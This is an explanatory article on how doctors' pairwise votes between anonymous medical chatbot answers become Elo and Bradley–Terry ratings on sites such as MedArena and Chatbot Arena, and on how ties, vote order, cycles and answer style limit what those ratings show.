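# Rating medical chatbots by doctors' pairwise preferences: how Elo-style scores work and how far they can be trusted

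## What a doctor's vote between two chatbot answers records

Medical chatbots answer health questions in ordinary prose using large language models, which learn to produce text from very large collections of writing. The medical journalist Spichak reports that more than 80% of physicians use AI tools in their practice, so hospitals and developers want to know which chatbot answers best. One way to find out is to show a doctor two answers to the same question, with the chatbots' names hidden, and ask which is better. That choice is a pairwise vote. Statistical methods, including one used in chess, rank the chatbots by turning many such votes into one rating for each, so the ratings lack any information the votes leave out.

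### A question about stents

One question on MedArena, a voting site for clinicians run by researchers at Stanford University, was what the primary patency rate is after stenting of the femoropopliteal artery. This rate is the share of cases in which the main artery of the thigh and knee stays open, without further treatment, after a doctor has put a mesh tube inside it. *MedArena.ai*, a set of slides (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2025), shows two answers. One gives a rate after a year of 60% to 70% with bare metal stents and roughly 80% to 90% with stents that release a drug. The other calls the rate "variable" and lists what it depends on, such as the length of the blockage, diabetes, smoking and the type of stent.

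On the site described in *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a clinician types a question and the site draws two chatbots at random from its list. Both write at the same time, and their answers appear side by side as Model A and Model B. Once both have finished, four buttons appear: prefer A, prefer B, tie, or prefer neither. The clinician can add a reason in a text box. They can also continue the conversation before voting, in which case the vote covers the whole exchange. After voting, they can ask something new or put the same question to two newly drawn chatbots.

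Hiding the names keeps a company's reputation out of the choice. The random draw keeps a chatbot from facing only weak opponents or only easy questions. Some studies also shuffle which answer comes first, in case readers favor the one they read first. Voters can still identify a chatbot despite the hidden names. Chatbot Arena, the public site MedArena's designers used as their model, discards conversations in which a chatbot's or a company's name appears, but a keyword filter can't stop a regular user from recognizing a chatbot by its formatting.

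The Stanford team uses the stent question to illustrate that clinicians sometimes preferred Google's Gemini to OpenAI's GPT-4o because its answer was more concise, less vague and easier to act on. A second example in the slides, about where in the brain watershed strokes occur, illustrates the opposite preference. The team attributes that preference to the favored answer being more thorough, even though it was vague and wordy. The ratings count both preferences as identical wins.

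### What a win leaves out

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, illustrate the loss with a simple model of a vote. The voter perceives the two answers as having qualities *a* and *b*, and finds an answer acceptable only if its perceived quality is at least *r*. If both answers fall below *r*, the voter rejects both. Otherwise, the voter picks the one that seems better.

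Suppose quality runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 6. If A's answer scores 9 and B's scores 7, A wins. A also wins with 6.5 against 2, though its answer barely passes and B's is far below the threshold. With 4 against 3, the doctor votes "neither". Without the fourth button, A would win this contest too, with an answer the doctor would not accept. A preference for A therefore shows the order of the two answers but not how far apart they were. Unless voters use the fourth button exactly as the model assumes, it also doesn't show whether A's answer was acceptable.

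Doctors may not all use MedArena's "prefer neither" button in the same way. Its wording is looser than that of Chatbot Arena's fourth button, "both are bad". One MedArena voter, comparing answers about a microscope image, wrote that both were wrong. Model A had mistaken a sign of dementia for a herpes infection, and Model B had mistaken brain tissue for liver. One doctor could easily vote for A because it at least recognized the organ, and another could just as easily reject both.

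Other ways of judging chatbots keep some of what a vote discards, at a price.

| Measure | The judgment | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise vote | A person picks the better of two answers | The order of the two, on any question at all | The level of quality, the size of the difference, the reason |
| Exam score | A marker checks chosen options against an answer key | The share of correct answers, cheaply and repeatably | Any task without a single right option |
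| 1-to-5 rating | A person gives one answer an overall grade | A level for each answer | The reason, and any guarantee that two people mean the same by "4" |
| Rubric score | A person grades one answer on a stated criterion | The level, and which criterion the answer failed | Speed, and whatever the criteria omit |
| Language-model verdict | A second language model picks or grades | The form of a human judgment, at low cost | The doctor |

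On MOOVE, a platform where clinicians both vote and grade, the rubric runs from −2 to +2. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) defines −2 as a severe failure, dangerous or materially misleading, and −1 as notable issues that could mislead or omit something important. Anyone can use these grades to calculate the share of a chatbot's answers that scored −1 or below, but no number of votes can provide that share, because votes only compare answers with each other. If every chatbot on a list became worse by the same amount, the wins and losses could stay the same.

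Physicians can also grade answers for harm without comparing them to each other. In July 2026 a benchmark called NOHARM tested several chatbots on 1,100 real clinical cases and used roughly 13,000 physician annotations to score the answers for harm to patients, according to Fortune (2026). Such grading takes a great deal of expert time, which is the usual objection to it and the reason some evaluators use a language model instead. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes such a judge as a scalable way to approximate human preferences that would otherwise be very expensive to collect. But Elhassan and colleagues cite studies in which model judges favored their own writing, longer answers, or an answer in a particular position on the page.

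### Why ask for a vote at all

Much of what doctors ask chatbots has no answer key. MedArena's users have requested an explanation of a thyroid drug for a patient, a sympathetic message about migraines, and a letter appealing an insurer's refusal to pay for a heart drug. Two good letters can differ in every sentence. Stanford HAI's *MedArena* (2025) points out that even in diagnosis, clinicians seldom have a set of predefined options. A doctor can compare two attempts at any of these tasks without a correct answer written in advance.

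Comparing may also be easier than grading. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, chose pairwise votes because a consistent grading rubric is hard to set across a large crowd of strangers. The best evidence for this choice comes from Chen and colleagues, who studied 1.26 million votes that Chatbot Arena's users cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of chatbots whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and it averaged 17.1% over the whole period. People had become harder to satisfy, but in 2024, when most of the votes came in, the stronger chatbot's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. These voters were members of the public, and nobody has shown that doctors' standards move at the same pace, but the result is a good reason to distrust any comparison between grades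 from different years.

Doctors can grade single answers consistently, at least in a small panel with a fixed rubric. When Google tested its medical model Med-PaLM 2 this way in 2023, the physicians' agreement was very good on ten of twelve questions (a kappa above 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Pairwise votes have a clearer advantage on an open website, where raters come and go and nobody trains them.

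Medical exams now barely separate the best systems. The standard test is MedQA, whose 1,273 test questions imitate the US medical licensing exam. Google's first Med-PaLM scored 67.2% on it, and Med-PaLM 2 reached 86.5% in May 2023. In September 2026, Darwin, a model from the medical AI company OpenEvidence, scored 100% (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*).

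Newer exams have much the same problem. García-Hidalgo (2026), in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions*, tested twelve configurations of GPT and Claude models on Spain's January 2026 entrance exams for specialty training. The best answered 94.8% of 839 questions correctly. All twelve answered 668 of 828 questions correctly, so about four in five questions did not help tell them apart. Question difficulty for human candidates also correlated only moderately with difficulty for the models (0.40), so it is risky to interpret a model's mark in the same way as a candidate's.

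Open-ended tasks still show clear differences between systems. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared three general models with two specialized clinical tools. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports the figures from the later journal version. The best and worst scores were 97.4% and 88.4% on licensing-exam questions, a gap of 9 points, and 88.0% and 61.3% on realistic health conversations, a gap of almost 27 points. These results support testing with open-ended questions, but votes are only one way to score the answers.

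### From a public website to a panel of physicians

Chatbot Arena opened in spring 2023 as a free site where anyone could enter any prompt, vote on two anonymous answers and then see which models wrote them. LMSYS, a collaboration that included researchers at Berkeley, Stanford and other universities, ran the site. Chiang and colleagues report that it had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users by January 2024, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) puts the later total at more than 3 million. Specialists then adopted the format. *DSArena* (2026) presents a version for data science and mentions others for programming and for questions about scientific literature, and MedArena is the version for clinicians.

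Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*, first had physicians grade answers to 140 consumer health questions one at a time. The grades did not clearly separate Med-PaLM 2's answers from those written by other physicians. The team then had physicians compare answers in pairs, and enlarged the set to 1,066 questions. Differences now appeared, but because both changes were made at once, it is impossible to tell how much came from the pairing and how much from the added questions.

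The raters came from a pool of 15 physicians in the US, the UK and India. They did not know the source of each answer and saw the two in random order. For each pair they answered nine questions rather than casting one overall vote, and they could call a tie on any question: which answer better reflected medical consensus; which showed better comprehension, recall and reasoning, each judged separately; which contained more that it shouldn't; which left out more that was important; which was biased toward some demographic group; which could cause more severe harm; and which was more likely to cause harm.

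Raters preferred Med-PaLM 2's answers to the physicians' on eight of the nine rating questions, including medical consensus, where they chose the model 72.9% of the time. The exception was inaccurate or irrelevant content, where the physicians' answers did better. Length may explain part of both results. On the smaller question set, the median answer was 794 characters for the model and about 338 for the physicians, and a longer answer leaves out less but has more room for things that don't belong. With a single overall vote, the model might have won, and the result would have hidden its weakness on inaccurate or irrelevant content.

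Voting by axis has its own problems. It takes nine judgments instead of one, which a busy doctor on a free website is unlikely to give. The nine are probably not independent either, since a rater who likes an answer may well also credit it with better reasoning and less risk. And a vote on harm shows only that one answer is less likely to hurt a patient than another, not that it is safe. To assess safety, Singhal and colleagues had to go back to grading single answers. On a set of deliberately difficult questions, physicians rated 90.6% of Med-PaLM 2's answers as carrying a low risk of harm, against 79.4% for its predecessor, so nearly one in ten of the better model's answers still did not get that rating.

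MedArena asks doctors for one overall preference, so each doctor decides privately how much accuracy, detail, clarity and caution should count. The usefulness of the resulting ranking depends on whether there are enough votes to be confident in the order of the chatbots, whether other doctors asking other questions would arrive at the same order, and whether the chatbots that doctors prefer are also less likely to harm a patient.

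## How votes become ratings: Elo and the Bradley–Terry model

Arpad Elo, an American physicist and chess master, devised a system that predicts the result of a chess game from the two players' ratings. Chess organizations have used it for more than 60 years, and Chatbot Arena adopted it in 2023 to rank chatbots. MedArena's team also calculates Elo ratings, but bases its main leaderboard on the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Both methods use the same formula to turn a rating gap into a chance of winning. Elo updates two ratings after each vote, while the Bradley–Terry model finds the ratings that best fit all the votes together.

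### Elo, one vote at a time

Suppose chatbot A's rating is *d* points above chatbot B's. Before the vote, A's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

If ties are impossible, *E* is A's chance of winning. The 400 is a convention that makes a gap of 400 points mean odds of 10 to 1. After the vote, A's rating changes by

K × (S − E)

where *S*, the actual score, is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. *K* sets the size of the steps, since no single vote can move a rating by more than *K* points. Wu and colleagues started every MedArena chatbot at 1000 and used a *K* of 4, following Chatbot Arena.

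Two new chatbots rated 1000 each have an expected score of 0.5. The winner gains 4 × (1 − 0.5) = 2 points and the loser loses 2, so they move to 1002 and 998. A surprising result moves the ratings further. If one chatbot is rated 1050 and the other 950, their expected scores are 0.64 and 0.36. A win for the favorite shifts each rating by about 1.4 points, and a win for the underdog shifts each by about 2.6.

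The same formula converts any gap on a leaderboard into a forecast:

| Rating gap | Chance that the higher-rated chatbot wins | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 10 | 51% | 1.06 to 1 |
| 35 | 55% | 1.2 to 1 |
| 100 | 64% | 1.8 to 1 |
| 200 | 76% | 3.2 to 1 |
| 400 | 91% | 10 to 1 |

A gap that looks large on a leaderboard can make little practical difference. A chatbot with a 35-point lead still loses about 45% of its votes against the lower-rated one. These percentages measure how often doctors prefer a chatbot's answers, not how often the answers are correct.

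### Vote order, step size and slow starts

Suppose A and B both start at 1000 and meet ten times. A wins the first five votes and B wins the last five. B finishes ahead because Elo awards more points for beating a higher-rated opponent, and A had the higher rating when B started winning. With *K* at 4, the final gap is about one point. With *K* at 32, a common setting for novice chess players, it is 50 points, which gives B a 57% chance of winning the next vote under the Elo formula. If B had won its five votes first, A would be 50 points ahead.

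This is reasonable in chess because players improve, so last month's games are better evidence of their current strength than games from years ago. A fixed version of a chatbot doesn't change, so the order of its votes carries no information about it. Yet *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reports that when Chatbot Arena's developers recalculated their Elo ratings with the votes in reverse order, the ratings shifted substantially.

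A small *K* reduces this problem but makes ratings slower to correct. A new chatbot that is really 190 points weaker than its opponents, all rated 1000, will win about 25% of its votes. But it enters at 1000, where the formula gives it a 50% chance of winning each vote. With *K* = 4, its average change is therefore 4 × (0.25 − 0.50), a loss of about one point per vote. After 20 votes, its rating is still about 980. The losses shrink as the rating falls, so the chatbot needs nearly 140 votes to fall halfway to 810.

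This probably explains why MedArena gives Google's Gemini Flash 1.5 an Elo rating of 979 but a Bradley–Terry rating of 810. The chatbot ranks eighth of ten by Elo and last by Bradley–Terry, although its Bradley–Terry rating is very uncertain.

Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Elo Uncovered*, used simulated votes to study how the order of votes and the step size *K* affect Elo ratings. They generated 1,000 results between two chatbots with a known chance of winning, then replayed the same results in up to 10,000 different orders. When the better chatbot won at least 60% of the time, its lead was stable. When the chances were close to even, the two ratings kept crossing, and the final ranking could depend on the order of the votes. Averaging over 100 orders removed most of this instability, and adding more orders helped little. They also varied *K* from 1 to 64. Larger values made a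 single run less reliable for closely matched chatbots, though averaging reduced this effect.

Small values of *K* failed in a different way once there were three chatbots. In one simulation, A beat B 75% of the time and B beat C 51% of the time, so B should have finished about 7 points above C. With *K* at 1, B finished about 19 points below C, even after averaging over 100 orders of the votes. With *K* at 16, B finished about 8 points above C. The likely reason is again the slow start, because B lost many votes to A before A's rating had risen far enough for them to count as losses to a strong opponent. MedArena's *K* of 4 lies between the two settings, but its 1,571 votes are spread over 12 chatbots, or about 24 votes per possible pair.

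Boubdir and colleagues checked their findings on human votes about answers to 400 prompts. Two chatbots with a 64–36 record kept their order across the settings. For two with a 51–49 record, the result was unstable in a single run and steadier after 100 shuffles with a fairly small *K*. They advise averaging over at least 100 orderings of the votes, using a small *K* for close contests and a larger one for clear wins, and not assuming that A beats C because A beats B and B beats C.

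The advice on *K* is hard to follow on a real leaderboard, which contains both close and lopsided pairs and is meant to find out which are which. Chatbot Arena's team tried tuning *K*, then averaged the ratings over 1,000 shuffles of the votes. In December 2023, Chiang and colleagues announced a switch to the Bradley–Terry model, which has no *K* and doesn't depend on the order of the votes. They reasoned that Elo suits chess because players around the world can update their ratings game by game, but a voting site doesn't need this because it has its whole history of votes in one place.

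### Fitting all the votes together

The Bradley–Terry model gives each chatbot a strength, written here as s(A), s(B) and so on. The chance that A wins a vote against B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(B) − s(A)))

This is Elo's formula in different units, with e (about 2.718) in place of 10 and no division by 400. Unlike Elo, the Bradley–Terry method fits the strengths to all the votes at once. For any proposed set of strengths, the formula gives the probability of each vote. Multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood, which is the probability of the whole record of votes under those strengths. The fitted strengths are the ones that maximize the likelihood.

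Imagine three chatbots and 60 votes, 20 for each pair:

| Pair | Actual votes | Votes the fitted model expects |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 12–8 | 12.4–7.6 |
| B against C | 12–8 | 12.4–7.6 |
| A against C | 15–5 | 14.6–5.4 |

If *p* is the chance that A beats B, *q* the chance that B beats C and *r* the chance that A beats C, the likelihood is

L = p^12 × (1 − p)^8 × q^12 × (1 − q)^8 × r^15 × (1 − r)^5

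These three chances can't vary independently, because they all follow from the three strengths. The fit can start with equal strengths, so that every chance is 50% and each chatbot is expected to win 20 of its 40 votes. A won 27, so its strength must go up. C won 13, so its strength must go down. B won 20, as expected. A computer repeats such adjustments until each chatbot's expected wins equal its actual wins. Here this happens when A's strength is 0.494, B's is 0 and C's is −0.494. These strengths make the 60 votes about 29 times as probable as equal strengths would.

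Each adjustment depends on actual wins minus expected wins, as in Elo's update. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, describe the two methods as versions of one calculation. The Elo version takes one step per vote and its ratings never settle, which is useful only if the chatbots are changing and is otherwise a drawback. The Bradley–Terry version goes over the same votes repeatedly until it reaches the best fit. The order of the votes doesn't affect the result, because only the totals appear in the likelihood.

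The model can also multiply odds to forecast contests that never took place. Without the 20 votes between A and C, the remaining votes would give A odds of 12 to 8, or 1.5 to 1, over B, and B the same odds over C. The model would then put A's odds over C at 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, a 69% chance of winning. In the table, A won 75% of its votes against C, so the forecast would have been fairly close. A small clinical site depends heavily on such inferences because some pairs of chatbots will have been compared only a few times.

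### From strengths to leaderboard numbers

Adding 5 to all three strengths would leave the differences between them unchanged, so every forecast would stay the same. The votes therefore don't determine where the scale starts, and someone has to choose. The example above fixed B at zero. Chatbot Arena fixed Mixtral 8x7B's rating at 1,114 and measured the other chatbots from there, as Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*. In MedArena's comparison of Elo and Bradley–Terry ratings for ten chatbots, the Bradley–Terry ratings averaged exactly 1,000.

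A rating of 1100 on one site is therefore not comparable to 1100 on another. On a leaderboard with a fixed average, a chatbot's rating can also fall when a strong new chatbot is added, even if doctors' opinions of the first one haven't changed.

The strengths still have to be converted to the Elo scale. Ascent Stats' *Converting Bradley-Terry model parameters to Elo ratings* gives the multiplier as 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10, or about 173.7. Multiplying the example's strengths by this number and adding 1000 gives 1086 for A, 1000 for B and 914 for C.

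The multiplier matters when reading a rating gap as a chance of winning. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe multiplying the strengths by 400 and adding 1000, which they call purely cosmetic. This doesn't change the ranking, but it fits the usual Elo conversion only if the strengths are expressed in powers of 10. With powers of e, as in the formula above, a difference of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1. Multiplying by 400 turns that into a 400-point gap, which readers would take to mean odds of 10 to 1.

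### How to count a tie

Neither formula covers ties, so the analyst has to add a rule. In Elo, *S* becomes 0.5. If a chatbot rated 1100 ties with one rated 1000, its score of 0.5 is below the expected 0.64, so with a *K* of 4 it loses about 0.6 points and the other gains the same. In the Bradley–Terry model, a tie usually counts as half a win and half a loss for each side. Chatbot Arena's code did this by entering each win twice and each tie as one win plus one loss. The analyst can also drop ties and fit the model to the remaining votes.

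How ties are counted can change the gap between two ratings considerably. Suppose doctors compare two chatbots 100 times, prefer A 40 times, prefer B 20 times and call 40 ties. If each tie counts as half a win for both chatbots, A scores 60 out of 100 and leads by 70 points. If ties are dropped, A scores 40 out of 60 and leads by 120. The order can't change with only two chatbots, but it can with many, because some may tie more often than others.

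Counting a tie as half a win for each chatbot treats it as evidence that the two are equally good. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested this assumption on three sets of votes from Chatbot Arena, in which 30% to 40% were ties. They went through the votes in order and used the current ratings to predict each result, including ties, before updating them. Ignoring ties in the updates made the predictions slightly more accurate, by 3.0% in relative terms for Elo and 1.1% for an online form of the Bradley–Terry model. Discarding the same number of votes at random did not help, so the gain came from leaving out ties.

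Ties depended more on the question than on the chatbots. They were 37% more likely on the questions a language model graded easiest and 35% more likely on those it graded most objective, but hardly more likely when the two chatbots had similar ratings. The votes came from the general public, but the explanation fits medicine well. One MedArena user asked for the intubating dose of propofol, an anesthetic. Two chatbots of very different ability could both give the standard dose, and a tie between them would mostly show that the question was easy.

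Dropping ties is still not obviously right for a hospital. If two chatbots give equally good answers to 40% of its doctors' questions, the half-win rule keeps that useful information in the rating, whereas dropping ties bases the rating only on questions where somebody saw a difference. "Prefer neither" votes are harder to handle, because counting them as ties would give two unacceptable answers the same half-win each as two excellent ones. In describing their method, Wu and colleagues don't say how they counted either kind of vote, although both could affect the gaps between ratings.

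### When the assumptions fail

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that one number describes each chatbot. Suppose doctors prefer chatbot A to chatbot B 80% of the time on drug doses but only 30% of the time on letters to patients. If half the questions are of each kind, A wins 55% of the votes and leads by 35 points. That lead summarizes the votes correctly but describes neither task, since A is about 240 points ahead on doses and about 150 behind on letters. A clinic that wanted a chatbot only for letters and relied on the overall rating would choose the wrong one. A different mix of questions could also reverse the overall order.

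The strengths also have to stay the same over time, but companies update chatbots, sometimes without changing the name. Chatbot Arena at first pooled its votes for different versions of GPT-4. When Chiang and colleagues separated the March and June 2023 versions, the older one was rated 1201 and the newer one 1152. At the time, they could not tell whether users really preferred the older version or whether the users or the opponents had changed.

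A medical chatbot's answers can become outdated even if the chatbot doesn't change. One MedArena voter based a preference on a 2024 guideline update about when to start bicarbonate supplements. A chatbot trained before the update might have given a good answer in 2023 and an outdated one in 2025. A Bradley–Terry rating would average the chatbot's performance over the two periods, while an Elo rating would gradually shift to reflect its performance in the second. This is the best argument for using Elo on a long-running medical site, although an analyst could also refit the Bradley–Terry model to only the recent votes.

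Multiplying the probabilities of the votes is correct only if the votes are independent. A cardiologist who dislikes long answers might vote 30 times in one evening. The model treats these votes as 30 separate pieces of evidence, although they all reflect one person's taste and perhaps one patient's problem. Votes can also be dependent because a clinician puts the same question to more than one pair of chatbots. This dependence can tilt the ratings toward the preferences of the most active voters. It also makes the ratings look more certain than they are, and a bootstrap interval that resamples single votes will be too narrow for the same reason. On MedArena, 357 clinicians cast the 1,571 votes, and a small group of them voted far more often than the rest.

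Finally, the model does not allow cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Cycles can arise even when every doctor is consistent. Suppose three doctors compare answers about chest pain. An emergency physician wants brevity and ranks the chatbots A, B, C. An internist wants a full list of possible diagnoses and ranks them B, C, A. A family doctor wants wording that patients will understand and ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

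No set of strengths can reproduce this. If every pair gets the same number of votes, each chatbot wins half of its contests, and the model rates all three at 1000. It then forecasts 50% for every pair, but one chatbot in each pair actually wins 67% of the votes. A reader could conclude from the equal ratings that the choice of chatbot doesn't matter, although each of the three doctors has a clear favorite.

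With a cycle, the ratings also depend on how often the site shows each pair. If it shows A against B four times as often as each of the other two pairs, the same preferences give A a rating of about 1039, C 1000 and B about 961. A comes first even though two in three doctors prefer C to A.

Chiang and colleagues correct for this by giving more weight to votes on rarely shown pairs, as if every pair had come up equally often. In the example, this brings all three chatbots back to 1000. The company that now runs Chatbot Arena still uses such weights because it shows new and leading chatbots more often than others. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the company's policy of April 2026, states that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased however often each chatbot appears. Reweighting does stop the sampling from distorting the scores, but a single number per chatbot cannot express a cycle,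 so the scores are only the best approximation possible in that form.

It is still unclear how often doctors' preferences form cycles. Despite its warning about A, B and C, *Elo Uncovered* does not answer this, because its simulations included no votes between A and C, and its human votes linked four chatbots in a chain, without the closed loop a cycle requires. Its experiments show that Elo can put chatbots in the wrong order, but that is a fault in the calculation and can happen even when voters' preferences contain no cycle. To find a real cycle, a site needs enough votes on all three pairs to be confident which chatbot voters prefer in each.

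### Adding style to the equation

A doctor may prefer an answer because it is longer or better laid out. Style control tries to measure this effect by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry formula. With length as the only style feature, the chance that A wins becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B) + g × z))

Here *z* is the difference in length between the two answers, and *g* is a number that the fit estimates from the votes along with the strengths. If *g* is positive, longer answers get more votes than the strengths alone would predict. If *g* is zero, length has no such effect.

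Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, divide the difference in length between two answers by their combined length to get *z*. The same gap in tokens (words or pieces of words) therefore counts for more when the answers are short. A gap of 20 tokens gives a *z* of 0.02 in size for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40.

Suppose A's answer has 600 tokens and B's has 400, so that *z* is 0.2, and *g* is 1. If the two chatbots have equal strengths, the formula gives A a 55% chance of winning. An ordinary fit to many such votes would put A about 35 points ahead. A fit with the length term can attribute those points to length, but only if the lengths vary. If A always wrote 600 tokens and B always 400, we could not tell from votes between them alone whether doctors preferred A for its length or its medical content. The fit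 separates the two by using votes where A's answer was unusually short or B's unusually long, and votes on other chatbots.

Any feature that a computer can count can have its own term in the model. Li and colleagues used length, headers, bold text and lists. On Chatbot Arena, length had the strongest effect of these, and controlling for style moved GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most of the leading chatbots, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. For MedArena, Wu and colleagues added whether a response had citations. They found that bold text went with more wins and lists with fewer, while length had no clear effect of its own. Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the method to emoji and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*

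A style-controlled rating estimates how the chatbots would compare if their answers had the same length and layout. It may still misjudge medical content, because Li and colleagues warn that their analysis is observational and that length may be correlated with quality. For example, an answer about a blood thinner may be longer because it includes the drug interactions and the dose for patients with kidney disease. If doctors prefer it for that reason, the model can attribute part of their preference to length and lower the chatbot's rating. Li and colleagues propose randomized trials to separate the effect of length from that of quality. In medicine, such a trial could show doctors a long and a short version of the same clinical content and count how often they choose each.

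## The MedArena leaderboard

MedArena opened to clinicians in early March 2025 and had collected 1,571 votes by November 1. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking had the highest Bradley–Terry rating, narrowly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Wu and colleagues conclude that the ranking mainly reflects what clinicians find useful and that formatting and length have little effect on it. Their figures support this for most of the ranking, but not for the top.

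### Who votes, and how long they take

US clinicians can join MedArena by signing in through Doximity or by entering a National Provider Identifier. Doximity is a networking service for medical professionals that ties each account to a licensed clinician, and its members include more than 80% of US doctors. Every licensed US provider has an identifier, which the site checks automatically, but these numbers are public, so a valid number alone doesn't prove that the person entering it owns it. Clinicians in other countries must supply something like a national ID or an institutional email address, which MedArena doesn't verify because no international standard exists. In March 2025, Wu and colleagues reported that about a third of the site's 290 users were outside the United States.

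Among clinicians who stated their credentials, 84% were physicians, and most of the rest were physician assistants or nurse practitioners. Of all the clinicians, 62% had at least five years of licensed experience.

Clinicians took 2.5 minutes on average to judge a pair of answers. The median was only 55 seconds, but slow votes raised the average, with one in ten taking more than five and a half minutes. Wu and colleagues contrast this with the few seconds that a typical Chatbot Arena visitor spends. Still, 55 seconds is too short to read two answers properly. The median preferred answer had 4,386 characters and the median rejected one 3,804, so a typical pair has perhaps 1,300 words and takes about five minutes to read. Clinicians can start reading while the chatbots are still writing, but in March the writing took only about 17 seconds. Most voters must have skimmed, or stopped once they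 had found what they wanted.

### Twelve general-purpose chatbots

The team chose twelve popular chatbots that clinicians already used. Four are from Google, four from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. The other three, including one from the search company Perplexity, run on Meta's Llama models. Three of the chatbots can search the web and cite what they find, and five accept images. Critics object that Chatbot Arena, which also accepts unreleased models, lets developers enter private versions trained to do well there. MedArena prevents this by accepting only models already on the market.

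The leaderboard includes no medical products. OpenEvidence and Doximity's DoxGPT, both built for clinicians, had no interface through which MedArena could send them questions. A hospital choosing between a general chatbot and a specialized tool can therefore use the leaderboard to learn only about the general chatbot.

MedArena also lacks patient records. The chatbots' public interfaces do not comply with HIPAA, the US health privacy law, so the site asks clinicians not to enter information that could identify a patient. A doctor can describe a case in a few lines but can't paste in a month of notes, lab results and drug charts. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what they can test. A chatbot's rating is poor evidence of how well it can find the one important result in a long record, because that is a different skill from answering a short question.

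### What the clinicians asked

A small language model, GPT-4o-mini, sorted the questions by purpose. About a third were about medical knowledge or evidence, such as whether doctors routinely place stents inside the skull to treat stroke. Another third were about treatment and guidelines, and about a fifth were cases to diagnose. The rest were requests for help with communication, paperwork or something else, such as a simple explanation of a poor prognosis for a patient's family, or a template for an infertility workup. In about 20% of conversations, the clinician replied to the chatbots at least once before voting.

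MedArena's questions overlap with medical exams more than Wu and colleagues suggest. They see a mismatch because only a third of the questions asked for the kind of factual recall that they say exams measure. But licensing exams also test treatment and diagnosis, and knowledge, treatment and diagnosis together make up nearly nine in ten MedArena questions. One diagnostic question, about the next step in the workup for a healthy 50-year-old with a first seizure and normal lab results, could have come straight from such an exam. MedArena mostly adds an open-ended format, with no options to choose from, and a minority of tasks, such as letters and templates, that exams leave out.

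Clinicians wrote their own questions, which is an advantage over a fixed test, but it is also unclear how many of the questions came up in practice. Some are specific enough to suggest a real patient, such as one asking which oral antibiotics to prescribe at discharge for someone on two named drugs for pneumonia. Others seem to have been written just to try out the site. The March slides include "Hello" and a question from an apparent parent about whether to blend broccoli for a newborn.

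### The ranking of November 2025

The main leaderboard covers ten chatbots. Wu and colleagues left out two because they had too few votes.

| Chatbot | Bradley–Terry rating | 95% bootstrap interval | Share of votes won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1128 | 1093–1173 | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 1103 | 1074–1138 | 53% |
| Perplexity's Llama 3.1 Sonar | 1021 | 983–1064 | 41% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1007 | 959–1056 | 41% |
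| o3-mini | 992 | 955–1040 | 35% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 989 | 939–1041 | 38% |
| o1 | 981 | 934–1033 | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 952 | 899–1008 | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 865 | 812–921 | 23% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 792 | 541–943 | 20% |

The top model leads GPT-4o by 25 points, which corresponds to winning about 54% of the votes between them. This lead is not statistically significant (p = 0.149). Among models next to each other in the ranking, only GPT-4o and Perplexity's chatbot differ significantly (p = 0.047).

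Only two chatbots won more than half their votes, and the average win rate in the last column is about 38%. If every vote had a winner and each chatbot appeared equally often, the average would be 50%. It is probably lower because ties and "prefer neither" votes count as contests that nobody won. If so, between a fifth and a quarter of all votes had no winner, which makes the unexplained treatment of those votes in the ratings more important.

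Wu and colleagues found it interesting that GPT-4o did better than o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. The gap is 122 points, which means GPT-4o would be expected to win about two in three comparisons with o1. But Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which came first, is also a reasoning model, so the ranking doesn't show whether reasoning models in general suit clinicians.

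### A ranking made mostly in the spring

An earlier leaderboard, which Wu and colleagues dated April 23, 2025, had more than 1,200 votes from more than 300 clinicians. MedArena collected roughly 170 votes a week in its first seven weeks and fewer than 14 a week over the next six months. At least three quarters of the votes behind the November ranking were therefore already in the April one, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that a fresh sample would produce the same order.

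Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking ranked first on both dates. In April, GPT-4o was second and Gemini 2.5 Pro third, but the later paper's abstract lists them in the opposite order. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 had joined the site only on April 2 and had fewer votes than the older chatbots. Wu and colleagues found neither significantly better than its predecessor.

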